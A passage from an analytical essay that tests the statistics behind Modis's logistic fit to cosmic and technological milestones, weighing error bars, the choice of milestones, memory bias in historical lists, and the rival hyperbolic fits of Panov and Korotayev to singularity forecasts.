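| Midpoint X₀ | none | 27.89 |
| Chi-square | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Degrees of freedom | 25 | 24 |

The midpoint of 27.89 corresponds to 1990, but a small error in it would move the peak by decades. The peak would fall around 1945 if the true midpoint were one milestone earlier, and around 2029 if it were one milestone later.

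To calculate chi-square, Modis divided the distance between each point and the curve by the estimated error of that point, squared the result, and added up the results for all 27 points. The degrees of freedom are the number of points minus the number of adjustable parameters. If a curve is correct and the estimated errors are realistic, chi-square should be about equal to the degrees of freedom. The two are close enough for both curves that neither fit is bad.

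Modis summarised the comparison as a "70% confidence level compared to 30%". Each percentage is the probability that random scatter would produce a chi-square at least as large as the one found, if that curve were the true one. This probability is about 70 percent for the logistic, which has a chi-square of 20.2, and about 30 percent for the exponential, which has 28.3. The two percentages add up to 100 by coincidence and are not odds of 70 to 30 in favour of the logistic. Statisticians usually start to doubt a curve when this probability falls below 5 percent, and the exponential is well above that threshold.

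A fair comparison also has to allow for the logistic's extra parameter. An exponential is a logistic whose midpoint is infinitely far away, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential. Modis did not correct for this, but his published figures make the correction possible. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 to chi-square for each parameter, and the stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds 3.3 when there are 27 points. Lower totals are better. The AIC is 32.3 for the exponential and 26.2 for the logistic, and the BIC is 34.9 for the exponential and 30.1 for the logistic. The logistic still scores better, by margins that most statisticians would call fairly strong evidence, but all these totals depend on the error bars.

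### What the error bars were worth

Modis based the errors for most milestones on the spread of dates within each cluster, but admitted that he had assigned them arbitrarily for clusters with a single entry. He gave as an example the milestones of the last hundred years, which matter most for telling the logistic and exponential curves apart.

The error used in chi-square should be the size of the data's fluctuations around the long-term trend, so even a well-measured spread may be the wrong error to use. Modis (2007) explained this with Nobel prizes in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*. Everybody knows exactly how many prizes were awarded in each year of the Second World War, but the wartime gap is still a large fluctuation below the trend. He said that forecasters can usually make only a rough estimate of the size of such fluctuations. By the same reasoning, it does not help much that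 historians can date the internet to within a few years. The 27 intervals typically differ from the exponential by a factor of about 1.5, and that scatter is a better guide to the error than disagreements over dates.

Refitting the curves to Modis's published dates shows how much the weighting of the points matters. An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithms of the 27 intervals, with every point weighted equally, gives a = 0.7554 and b = −23.746, which is almost exactly his exponential. The same procedure cannot have produced his logistic, because an equally weighted logistic would have fit at least as well as the exponential. On the logarithmic scale, the squared errors of his logistic add up to 4.1, compared with 3.7 for his exponential.

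Modis therefore seems to have weighted the points equally for one curve and unequally for the other. If he then used the same error bars to calculate both chi-squares, the comparison was biased towards the logistic. An exponential fitted with those error bars would have had a chi-square of 28.3 or lower, so the gap between the curves would have been at most 8.1.

With equal weights for both, the best logistic has its midpoint at about milestone 28.9, which corresponds to the late 2010s. Its squared errors add up to 3.53, which is 0.17 less than the exponential's. The logistic's extra parameter would reduce the total by about 0.15 on average even if the exponential were true. The exponential now scores better on both AIC and BIC, though only by 0.7 and 2.0. The midpoint is also poorly constrained, since almost any position from shortly after milestone 27 onwards is statistically acceptable,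 as is a curve with no midpoint.

Equal weights are not obviously correct either, since some milestones have much better dates than others. But if the data determined the peak, changing the weights should not move it by almost thirty years. This shift supports the doubts Modis expressed about the fits in his 2006 review. His second estimate of the turning point in that review put the midpoint at milestone 32, which, with equal weights, fits the 2002 data about as well as 27.89.

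Modis also had a common-sense argument for the logistic. If the exponential held, milestones as important as the transistor would be arriving five days apart within 25 years, which he thought absurd. This is a good reason to expect the exponential to break down at some point, but not to think it had already done so by 1990, because a curve that bends at milestone 32 also avoids that result.

### The last interval

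The following table compares the last five intervals with the two published curves.

| No. | Milestone | Actual years to the next | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 901 | 587 | 432 |
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| 25 | Industrial revolution | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| 26 | Modern physics, radio, car | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| 27 | DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 45 | 29 | 42 |

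The exponential comes closer for the first four of these, although the two fits are almost equally close for modern physics. The logistic is clearly better only for the 45 years from the transistor to the internet. So the case for a peak rests mainly on this one interval, whose error is one of those Modis assigned arbitrarily.

The strength of that interval as evidence depends on the size of its error. If the error is 16 percent, this one point accounts for the whole gap of 8.1 between the two chi-squares, but if the error is as large as the usual scatter of the intervals, the point contributes only about 1.4. The actual interval is 1.57 times as long as the exponential predicts. That is a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, hardly more than the typical misfit, which is a factor of 1.5. Modis himself wrote that physicists consider a one-standard-deviation "discovery" worthless.

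The intervals had also stopped shrinking several times before. There are four earlier places on the list where an interval was at least 90 percent as long as the one before it:

| Milestones | First interval (years) | Second interval (years) | Next interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5.5 billion | 6.0 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 7 and 8 | 80 million | 75 million | 26.5 million |
| 10 and 11 | 11.9 million | 11.5 million | 2.9 million |
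| 22 and 23 | 997 | 901 | 316 |
| 26 and 27 | 50 | 45 | unknown in 2002 |

Each time, the next interval was only about a third as long, or less. Someone fitting a curve at any of those points might well have thought that the acceleration was over. Modis knew about this pattern and described the history of complexity as at least seven smaller S-curves, in which milestones crowd together for a while and then come at roughly regular intervals. He called the latest one "Scientific" and dated it from the Renaissance to modern physics, with complexity growing at a fairly constant rate in the twentieth century.

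On that account, a pause after modern physics is what one would expect at the end of a small S-curve, and it doesn't show that the large one has reached its midpoint. Modis expected the next small curve to be a downward step, but he based that on the large logistic fit. He also warned that the seven curves were only guides for the eye, since each segment had too few points for a proper fit.

Better dates alone probably couldn't close the gap. For the last interval to shrink from 45 years to the exponential's 29, the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy would have to move from 1950 to 1966, or the internet from 1995 to 1979. Neither change is plausible for the events that Modis named. The 45-year figure is fairly reliable if nothing important enough to count as a milestone happened in between.

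### Adding or removing one milestone

The personal computer is an obvious candidate for an additional milestone. If it is dated to 1978, when companies had begun to sell such machines in quantity, it splits the 45-year interval into intervals of 28 and 17 years. The published exponential fit gives 29 and 13 years at those positions, and the logistic fit gives 42 and 38. The new intervals are closer to the exponential, so adding this one milestone removes the evidence for a peak.

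Adding the electric telegraph, dated around 1840, would push the result the other way just as easily. It would split the interval after the industrial revolution, making the last four intervals 63, 60, 50 and 45 years. That looks much more like a process levelling off than Modis's own list does. None of these tests are in his papers, and the table compares them with his two published curves without refitting the curves.

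| Years to the next milestone | No. 25 | No. 26 | No. 27 | No. 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 130 | 61 | 29 | 13 |
| Logistic | 108 | 62 | 42 | 38 |
| Modis's list | 123 | 50 | 45 | unknown in 2002 |
| Personal computer added (1978) | 123 | 50 | 28 | 17 |
| Telegraph added (1840) | 63 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Modern physics removed | 173 | 45 | unknown in 2002 | none |

Removing a milestone can have the same effect as adding one. Without the modern physics milestone, the intervals fall from 173 to 45 years, a faster drop than in either curve.

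The personal computer may be less important than the milestones around it because it is only an application of the transistor. But the same reasoning would apply to the internet, which is an application of computers, and to the car and the radio, which are applications of earlier physics and engineering. The chi-squares do not reflect this uncertainty about which milestones belong on the list, because they are calculated for a fixed list, and error bars on the milestones' dates do not capture it either.

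### Finding a midpoint before reaching it

Even with a perfect list, the fit would face a mathematical difficulty. Long before the midpoint, the life-cycle formula reduces to

complexity change ≈ Ma · e^(−aX₀) · e^(aX)

The early data can determine the steepness a and the product M·e^(−aX₀), but not the ceiling M and the midpoint X₀ separately, because a curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling looks the same in those data. At Modis's steepness, delaying the midpoint by one milestone multiplies the ceiling by 2.2. Moving the midpoint from 27.89 to 32 therefore makes the ceiling about 24 times as high without visibly changing the curve for most of cosmic history.

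Modis had studied this kind of uncertainty with Debecker in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They made some 35,000 fits to simulated data, varying the size of the errors and the portion of the S-curve that the data covered, and recorded how far the fitted parameters could be from the true ones. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10 percent, the ceiling will be uncertain by less than 20 percent, with 90 percent confidence.

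The milestones meet neither condition. The last one with a measured value is number 27, where Modis's logistic has reached only a third of its ceiling. The intervals also scatter by much more than 10 percent. The rule doesn't cover data this poor, but the uncertainty must be considerably larger than 20 percent.

The error is also likely to make the curve flatten too early and too low. According to Modis, all fitting programs tend to do this to S-curves, and noisy data make it worse. His usual remedy was to repeat the fit with different weights and keep the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low after ten years. In 2002 he published only one logistic fit to the 28 milestones, with a ceiling of 0.1375. The equally weighted fit has a ceiling of about 0.21 and a later peak, so his usual remedy would have favoured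 it.

All of this assumes that the curve is a logistic. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that there are many other S-shaped curves, which differ in how the force that slows growth builds up. In a logistic, it builds up in proportion to the growth already achieved, but in other processes it may be negligible at first and then set in suddenly, leaving no trace in the early data. The essay's example is a new technology whose first users are enthusiasts. If ordinary buyers behave differently, sales to enthusiasts can't be used to predict when the market will fill up.

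The paper version, *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), adds that the ceiling and the rest of the curve can be estimated well once growth has passed the midpoint, if the curve is known to be symmetrical. Modis assumed the symmetry. The highest of his 27 values is the last one, so his data contain no decline from a peak to show that growth had passed the midpoint.

In 2025, Modis fitted the life-cycle curve to his new list, which ends with artificial intelligence as milestone 14. Using all 128 events, he got a steepness of 0.7907, a ceiling of 0.1945 and a midpoint of 13.75. Using only the 56 events that his sources mentioned at least twice, he got 0.8119, 0.1849 and 13.71. The frequently mentioned events dominate both sets, so the close agreement between the two fits is less reassuring than it seems.

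Both midpoints correspond to about 2015. The last measured value on this list is for milestone 13, the internet, and is again the highest. In both 2002 and 2025, the fitted peak therefore came within one milestone after the last measured value. Modis also says the six milestones since the Renaissance heavily influenced the new forecasts. Only five of them had measured values at the time, and the curve has three adjustable parameters.

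S-curves fitted to the same data can have midpoints far apart, as a current dispute over progress in artificial intelligence shows. The evaluation organisation METR had reported that AI capabilities had grown exponentially since 2019, and said that S-curves fitted to its data had midpoints only far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put the midpoint in the past.

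### R-squared

In his review of *The Singularity Is Near*, Modis criticised Kurzweil for presenting R² as evidence that his exponential fits were good. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with 1 as the maximum. Modis drew a steep line and a nearly flat one, which correlate perfectly even though one describes the other terribly. He recommended using chi-square per degree of freedom instead, or simply the sum of the squared differences.

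His conclusion is sound, and his own milestones illustrate it better than the two lines do. On a logarithmic scale, his exponential and logistic fits both have an R² of 0.996. The trend covers such a wide range that any curve with roughly the right slope has an R² close to 1, so a high R² is not evidence that growth is exponential rather than logistic.

Modis repeated the criticism in 2012 using US gross domestic product, which Kurzweil had described as exponential. He found a chi-square of 1,112 for a logistic and 3,250 for an exponential, and called the logistic three times better. But a chi-square is hard to interpret without knowing the errors and the number of data points. If he used annual figures, there were about 80 points, and an acceptable chi-square would also be about 80. In that case, either his error estimates were much too small or neither curve fit the data.

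Modis has not followed his own advice. He judged his fit to Coren's transitions by a correlation coefficient, saying that he could not estimate chi-square there. His papers of 2025 and 2026 give no chi-square for the milestones either, but report an R² of 0.985 for all the events and 0.980 for the major ones. He also gives the slope and intercept of a line through fitted and actual values, which would reveal the problem in his example of the steep and flat lines. But he does not report how well an exponential fits the same data.

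An exponential can have a high R² even when it fits the early milestones badly. A curve that grows by 57 percent at each milestone and reaches 0.0352 at the internet has an R² of 0.96 against the 13 values from the dates in the 2026 paper. Yet it puts only about 6,300 years between the domestication of fire and the emergence of Homo sapiens, where the list has 400,000. This error barely lowers R² because, without logarithms, the early values are all practically zero.

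### Fifteen billion more years

Modis's estimate that the universe has roughly 15 billion years left relies on the symmetry of the fitted curve. The formula makes the curve symmetric, and there are no measured values after the peak to test that symmetry.

Symmetry alone also does not imply that the universe has 15 billion years left. A logistic curve never reaches its ceiling, so it has no last milestone. To get a finite future, one has to count only as many milestones after the midpoint as came before it, and the fit gives no reason to stop there. Late on the curve, each interval is 2.2 times as long as the one before, so counting one more milestone would more than double the estimate of the universe's remaining life, and leaving one out would cut it by more than half.

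In 2022, Modis noted that dropping the first two milestones, the Big Bang and the origin of the Milky Way, would change the fitted curves "only imperceptibly". The shorter list begins with the solar system, and he took this as rough support for his midpoint because the sun is also near the middle of its life, at 4.6 billion years old with about 5.5 billion to go. But nearly the same curve is then matched to an end about 5 billion years away instead of 15 billion.

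## How the making of lists can produce the pattern

Modis ends his 2012 chapter with an afterthought, headed "Playing the Devil's Advocate", in which he asks whether there has been any acceleration at all. He first recalls a woman who told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was just as important as the internet. He wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone in a thousand years will know what Facebook was. People know recent events best, he reasons, and the further back they search, the fewer events still stand out. He grants that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of his milestones.

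This objection is more basic than doubts about particular dates or curves, because even a list with perfect dates could have intervals that shrink towards the year someone compiled it. The apparent approach to a singularity would then have nothing to do with 2045, the present or any other particular year. Modis recognised this possibility but did not test it.

### Schmidhuber's rule for memory

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed a more exact version in 2006. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he began with his own list of turning points, which covers 40,000 years of human history. Each turning point is half as far from the year 2040 as the one before. Counting in lifetimes of 80 years, he put agriculture at 128 lifetimes before 2040, writing at 64, the first steam engines at 4, and personal computers and the World Wide Web at half a lifetime. He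 thought the errors in the dates were not much more than 10 percent.

He then advised readers to be skeptical of the list. Born in 1963, he could not expect to live long past 2040, and he very much wanted to witness the moment when history converged, so he had a motive to notice events that fitted. The list looks easy to fill. Its entry for about 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, guns, the Renaissance, printing and the Reformation, which span some three hundred years. With so many events to choose from, he could have found one for almost any date in the late Middle Ages.

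Schmidhuber suggests that people and societies give equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that double in length as they recede. The events of two to four lifetimes ago would then take up about as much room in history books as the events of four to eight lifetimes ago. He imagines a historian in 1525 who dates printing in Europe to 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later, and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the dates converge on 1540. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporaries, so they may share a bias that people of other periods would not.

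He also mentions a steeper kind of forgetting, in which the memory given to everything older than n years shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That version does not match Modis's milestones. If the oldest is 15.5 billion years old, it would put the 28th at about 550 million years ago, but the 28th is the internet. The doubling rule fits much better.

### The same list from 1500 and from 2000

To illustrate what the doubling rule would do, suppose that compilers in every period list one event from 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40, and so on. This simple model makes no assumption about how fast history really moved.

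| Years before the list | Years to the next event | List made in 1500 | List made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 320 | 860 | 1360 |
| 320 | 160 | 1180 | 1680 |
| 160 | 80 | 1340 | 1840 |
| 80 | 40 | 1420 | 1920 |
| 40 | 20 | 1460 | 1960 |
| 20 | 10 | 1480 | 1980 |
| 10 | none yet | 1490 | 1990 |

Both compilers find that each interval is half as long as the one before. If they extend the series, both also find that the intervals shrink to zero in the year they are writing. In general, if each event is r times as old as the next, the interval after an event of age A is A(1 − 1/r), and each interval is 1/r times as long as the one before.

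For Modis's 28 dates, r averages about 2.25, while complexity change grows by a factor of about 2.1 per milestone in the exponential he fitted. Most of the difference comes from the long step between the transistor and the internet. From the Big Bang to the transistor, r averages 2.12. A model with no acceleration therefore gives almost exactly the slope Modis found.

This doesn't prove that memory is the cause. Modis grouped his entries into widening buckets, which also pushes the dates towards this pattern, as would a real acceleration towards a climax around 2000. But if memory were the cause, the climax would fall later in lists compiled later, whereas a real acceleration would keep it at a fixed date.

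In his 2006 Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly argued that the apparent date of the singularity moves with the date when Kurzweil's chart is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later because he still thinks a technological singularity is an illusion that always seems about to happen.

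Modis's dates can be used to check part of this. In an exponential fitted only to the milestones up to the Renaissance, the intervals between milestones shrink to zero around 1940. If the fit includes milestones up to the industrial revolution, they shrink to zero around 2010. So if Franklin's contemporaries had had Modis's list, they would have expected the singularity two centuries later. To find one in 1800, they would have needed their own list, with many eighteenth-century events that later compilers dropped.

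Kelly's illusion therefore depends on forgetting, although he suggests that it follows from the shape of the curve when he says that any log-log graph has a singularity at the present. If a milestone had come every hundred years and people remembered them all, the intervals on Kurzweil's chart would form a flat line. But the dates of 1940 and 2010 do not rule out memory as an explanation, because a compiler who spaces events by their distance from 2000 will produce a list whose early parts already point to roughly 2000. A single list made at one time is not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

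Memory in the ordinary sense also cannot explain the crowding among the older milestones, since nobody remembers events such as the appearance of the first flowering plants. The compilers' interests may have had a similar effect. Eight consecutive milestones, numbers 10 to 17, cover the period from 28.5 million to about 106,000 years ago, and all of them concern apes and humans. The list follows a single branch of the tree of life, in finer detail the closer it gets to modern humans. Modis acknowledges that he was describing an "anthropic Universe" and had largely overlooked recent change elsewhere. He defends this with a large metaphysical assumption, the physicist John Wheeler's idea that the laws of physics themselves depend on consciousness.

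### Missing events near the present

A second bias works in the opposite direction. In *2006*, an essay on the history of artificial intelligence, Schmidhuber (2007) observed that the more recent an event is, the harder it is to judge its long-term significance. He included a mathematical theory of universal AI among the last developments on his own list, then asked whether anyone would consider it a milestone in the future. Other compilers avoid the problem by stopping early. None of the twelve outside lists that Modis used has an entry after 1900, apart from those that stand for the present.

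This affects the fitted curve differently depending on how the coverage ends. The next table uses hypothetical events that lie 800, 400, 200, 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 years before 2000, a sequence with no slowdown.

| What the compiler does | Years between successive events |
|---|---|
| Lists everything | 400, 200, 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 |
| Stops at 1950 | 400, 200, 100, 50 |
| Leaves out the events of 1975 and 1987 | 400, 200, 100, 50, 44 |
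| Modis's last five intervals, for comparison | 901, 316, 123, 50, 45 |

Patchy coverage of recent decades distorts the measured intervals, while a list that simply stops does not, because its intervals keep halving until the end. A compiler who is unsure about the last few decades, but includes one recent event too big to ignore, ends up with a final interval that is far too long. In a logistic fit, that gap can then look like the top of the curve. Modis's list resembles this case, which is a concern because his argument for a peak rests mainly on the last interval, of 45 years. If his intervals had kept shrinking at their average rate after the transistor, there would have been new milestones around 1976, 1989 and 1995, but his list has only the last of these.

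Modis offers a partial answer in his 2012 chapter. He says that the significance of the internet became clear as it spread, and that of nuclear energy long before anyone used it. If milestones were that obvious, compilers would not miss recent ones. But he took both examples from milestones already on his list, so they are not evidence about events that people were slow to recognise. The transistor, which shares a milestone with nuclear energy, fits his argument less well. Schmidhuber notes that Julius Lilienfeld patented the concept in the 1920s, some twenty years before the 1948 versions.

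Milder neglect of recent events would not produce a peak, but it can produce a singularity a couple of decades after the date of the list. Suppose compilers space events as if each were 21 years older than it is. The intervals still shrink by a constant factor, but they now shrink to zero 21 years after the date of the list. Modis's exponential follows this pattern. He counted his dates back from 2000, and the intervals shrink to zero around 2021.

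List makers who forget old events therefore exaggerate the acceleration that Kurzweil's argument depends on. They can also create the slowdown that Modis found by hesitating to include recent events.

### An invention every week

Kurzweil's opening chart has the same gap before the present. In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years before the book appeared. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that computers would become genuinely intelligent, and he hoped it would happen soon. But when he extended the chart's line to the previous month, it implied that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart, and he asked what had happened to them.

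On a line like Kurzweil's, the wait from each event to the next is roughly a fixed fraction of the first event's age. If the wait was about 250 years for events from a thousand years ago, it must be about a week for events from a month ago.

Kurzweil replied by email that it "isn't valid to extend a log-log plot". He wrote that such a plot only shows that something has accelerated in the past, and that it cannot go into the future because its time axis is logarithmic. To extend a trend, he wrote, one should first check that the underlying technology will not reach a limit, and then plot time on a linear axis. He said he had done this elsewhere in the book, in a chart of how long people took to adopt technologies such as the telephone, television and the mobile phone. Kelly then used Drum's version of the chart in his essay. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006)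 called the extension "utterly invalid" and repeated that the graphs were only meant to show past acceleration.

Kurzweil is right that the chart cannot forecast anything. Its logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present, so it has no room for 2045. But Drum extended the line only to the previous month, and the axis has room for every date up to then. The line implied weekly inventions during a period that Drum's readers had just lived through, and they had not occurred. Kurzweil's reply does not explain why. Either the intervals had stopped shrinking at the old rate by the 1970s, or the line was straight partly because the person drawing it was looking back from a particular date.

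Plotting the same points on a linear time axis would not fix the chart either. If waits are a fixed fraction of age, the points would follow a curve that drops ever more steeply towards the present. Kurzweil's adoption times may be a sounder basis for a forecast, but they measure how quickly people take up inventions, not how often major ones occur.

In his reply he thus gives up the milestone charts as evidence of when a singularity might come but keeps them as evidence that change accelerated in the past. Schmidhuber's rule most directly challenges that remaining claim. The way the chart is constructed also helps produce the slope at its recent end. An event can be plotted with its wait until the next event only after that next event has happened, so an event from ten years ago cannot have a wait longer than ten years. Recent milestones that will have longer waits are therefore missing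 from the chart.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Chronicles from earlier centuries would provide the most direct test. If the intervals in lists written in 1500 and 1800 shrank towards the year each list was written, memory would be the better explanation. Neither Modis nor Schmidhuber tried this, though Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525.

Modis's own second list, made more than twenty years after the first, is a weak substitute. Under the doubling rule, new milestones should have filled the years since 1970 and some older ones should have merged. Instead, the recent dates barely moved, and he added only artificial intelligence. This is only slight evidence against memory as the whole explanation, because Modis knew his first list well when he made the second.

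Another approach is to decide what counts as a turning point before looking at the dates. Robert Aunger took this approach in *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history* (2007), published in the same journal as Modis's original paper. He noted that the canonical milestones include an asteroid collision, the first orangutan, the invention of zero and the transistor, which do not seem to belong to any one category. He also accused earlier studies of starting from a straight line and then finding events to fit it. This is not quite fair to Modis, who grouped other people's entries and did not pick events to match a line, although he did choose the groups after seeing the data.

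Aunger's own criterion comes from thermodynamics. A major transition has to begin with a new source of energy, which leads to a new form of organisation and then to new means of controlling it. In one of his examples, the steam engine comes first, followed by the democratic nation-state and the corporation, and then by canals, roads and railways as the means of control. His table has sixteen such transitions, from the first atoms to nuclear power.

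The first three of Aunger's transitions, which produced atoms, stars and galaxies, each took longer than the one before. The transitions speed up only once there is life on Earth, and Aunger attributes this acceleration to the ability of living things to pass on information. The lack of a single trend counts against Modis's practice of fitting one curve to everything since the Big Bang.

The four latest transitions bear directly on whether change has peaked.

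| Energy source | Start (years before 2000) | Years the transition took | Years since the previous transition ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 250 | 50 | 250 |
| Electricity | 150 | 30 | 50 |
| Oil and the combustion engine | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Nuclear power | 40 | 25 | 20 |

Aunger concluded that the pace of major technological change had levelled off about a hundred years ago, when the length of transitions settled at 25 to 30 years. He thought societies might be unable to absorb change any faster, and he considered a singularity implausible. He expected the next transition to begin around 2010. But the waits between transitions, listed in the last column of his table, were still falling, from 50 years to 30 to 20. Modis could cite the lengths and Kurzweil the waits, but either would be relying on three or four numbers.

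Aunger (2007) did not fully escape the bias of earlier compilers either. He drew most of the candidate events in *Major transitions in ‘big’ history* from fourteen existing sources, including Sagan, Coren and Modis. His criteria could reject events from those lists, but could do little to recover events that every compiler had forgotten. He also counted a new energy source only if the organisation it created lasted long enough to leave evidence today, which favours recent ones. Where a date was poorly known, as with early forms of social organisation, he estimated it from the events before and after. That is reasonable for a chronology, but dates estimated this way cannot be used to test the spacing between events.

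His figures for energy are more useful, because they do not depend on how many events anyone remembers. They measure the energy, in ergs, that flows each second through a gram of a system. The figure is 1,000 for a simple cell, 100,000 for a farmer with a plough, and 3.2 million for an American around 2000. It rose a hundredfold over about 3.5 billion years and another 32-fold in the last thousand years. The figures may be rough, and an American is an extreme choice to represent humanity, but forgetting cannot easily explain a difference that large. At least some of the long-run acceleration is therefore probably real. The figures do not help settle the dispute over a peak, because they stop at about 2000.

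## Other curves fitted to similar milestones

Modis fitted only two curves to his milestones, but other researchers have fitted more, both to his list and to similar lists of their own. Several found that the intervals between milestones shrink to zero at a definite date, an outcome Modis rejected as absurd. To compare their results with his, one first has to rewrite his exponential as a function of calendar time instead of milestone number.

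### From milestone number to calendar time

Suppose each interval is a fixed fraction q of the one before. If the interval after some milestone lasts D years, the following ones last qD, q²D and so on, and together they last

D + qD + q²D + … = D / (1 − q)

The time left until the series ends is therefore always the same multiple of the current interval. If the milestone happens in year t and the series ends in year S, then S − t = D / (1 − q). The frequency of milestones is 1/D, so

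milestones per year = C / (S − t), where C = 1 / (1 − q)

This is a hyperbola. The frequency doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and it becomes infinite in year S.

In Modis's exponential, q is 0.47 and C is about 1.9. The interval after the internet is 13.4 years, so all the remaining intervals add up to 13.4 / 0.53, or about 25 years. In 2002, Modis counted them "from now", which puts the end in 2025. He remarked that people still alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that can ever take place. In his later update, he dated the first three predicted milestones to 2008, 2015 and 2018, so he was now counting from 1995, the date of the internet milestone. The series then ends in 2020. The later method is more consistent, because an interval begins at a milestone, not when a paper is published.

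Kurzweil's rule that the rate of change doubles every decade describes an exponential curve rather than a hyperbola. Starting 80 years before a hyperbola reaches its singularity, successive doublings take 40, 20, 10 and 5 years. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, noticed that Kurzweil had overlooked this difference in his own book. Kurzweil printed a graph of 1/x to explain what a mathematical singularity is, a few pages after a milestone chart with the same shape, but still called the milestone trend exponential.

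An exponential in calendar time does not fit the milestones over the whole of history. On Modis's list, the interval after the origin of life is 2 billion years and the interval after the transistor is 45 years. On an exponential through those two points, the frequency of milestones doubles about every 157 million years. Milestones would then have been 57 years apart at the time of the asteroid collision, but the interval on the list is 26 million years. This does not count against Kurzweil's rule for the price of computing, which covers about a century.

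### Panov's nineteen transitions

Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, compiled a list of milestones at about the same time as Modis, without knowing of Modis's work. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) treats human history as a continuation of the history of the biosphere and lists nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the information revolution, dated 1950. Others include the Cambrian explosion, the first stone tools, the Neolithic revolution and the start of the Middle Ages.

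Panov numbered the transitions from 0 to 18 and assumed that the time left until the end date shrinks by a constant factor a at each step:

tₙ = S − T / aⁿ

Here tₙ is the date of transition n and T is the length of the whole period. If the formula holds, the logarithm of S − tₙ falls along a straight line as n increases. Panov's best fit has a = 2.67 ± 0.15, so each interval is about 37 percent of the one before, and the end date is 2004 ± 15 years. He considered his dates good enough because moving any of them by up to 30 percent of its age would do no harm. He was more cautious about which events belonged on the list, saying no exact method existed for choosing them.

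Panov also warned that the formula only describes the past and "can not be used for any serious prediction" of the far future. But he did extend it one step backwards to estimate how long chemistry had taken to produce life. He got 5 to 7 billion years, while the evidence he cited for the Earth allowed less than 0.2 billion. If this is treated as a test of the formula on a transition outside the list, the formula fails by a factor of at least 25. Panov instead hypothesized that the chemical stage had taken place on older planets and that its products had reached the Earth through space. That may be true, but an estimate that fits only if life came from elsewhere in the Galaxy doesn't support the formula.

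Panov did not expect the frequency of transitions to become infinite either. According to *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, he later argued that limited resources would prevent it, and called the coming turning point the "crisis of crises".

### Korotayev's hyperbolas

Korotayev works in Moscow on big history, the study of the past from the Big Bang to the present. At first he doubted both lists and had many complaints about their events and dates, but he began to take them seriously after fitting the same formula to each. He calculated the frequency at each milestone as one divided by the interval to the next, then searched for the end date that gave the best fit.

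For Modis's milestones from the formation of the Milky Way onwards, Korotayev found

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

and for Panov's transitions

milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

The R² values are 0.9989 and 0.9991. Korotayev simplified both formulas slightly by rounding the exponent of the remaining time to 1. In the original fits, it was 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's. Since the coefficient in each formula is near 2, there should be about one milestone per century 200 years before the end, and about one per millennium 2,000 years before it.

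Korotayev also corrected what he took to be a misprint in Modis's magazine article. He assigned the date of 19,200 years ago to techniques for starting fire and the date of 11,000 years ago to agriculture. Swapping these two labels doesn't change the fit.

Korotayev was most impressed that the two lists agreed although they had little in common. Of Panov's 30 sources, 18 were works by Russian scientists, and none was among Modis's. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date on both lists. The lists' agreement is evidence against the suspicion that Modis's pattern came only from sorting hundreds of entries into ever wider buckets, because Panov did no such sorting.

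It is much weaker evidence against the effects of memory, because both men looked back from around 2000. Under Schmidhuber's rule, two historians who shared no sources would still both produce a hyperbola that ends near the time of writing or a few decades later.

The high R² values are little evidence for these curves, as with Modis's own fits, because the frequencies vary by a factor of more than a hundred million. A hyperbola was also unlikely to fit badly. Most of Modis's milestones are between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next one, so the interval to the next one is between a third and three quarters of the milestone's age. For these milestones, the frequency is within a factor of about 1.5 of a suitable hyperbola.

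Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, acknowledged a more extreme version of this problem. He had added a series of cosmic transitions, from the first instants after the Big Bang to the formation of later generations of stars. Their frequency falls as 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang, with an R² of 0.999996. He concedes that this fit "seems too good". When each epoch lasts far longer than everything before it, its length nearly equals the age of the universe at its end, so the formula follows from the definition of frequency.

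Even the coefficient comes from the method. Korotayev measured the age of the universe at the middle of each epoch. For such epochs, that age is about half the epoch's length, so frequency times age has to be about 0.5. He still thinks the slowdown is real, because the universe cooled ever more slowly and its cooling allowed atoms and stars to form. If he is right, the early universe does not belong on the same rising curve as life and technology. Aunger's transitions also suggest this.

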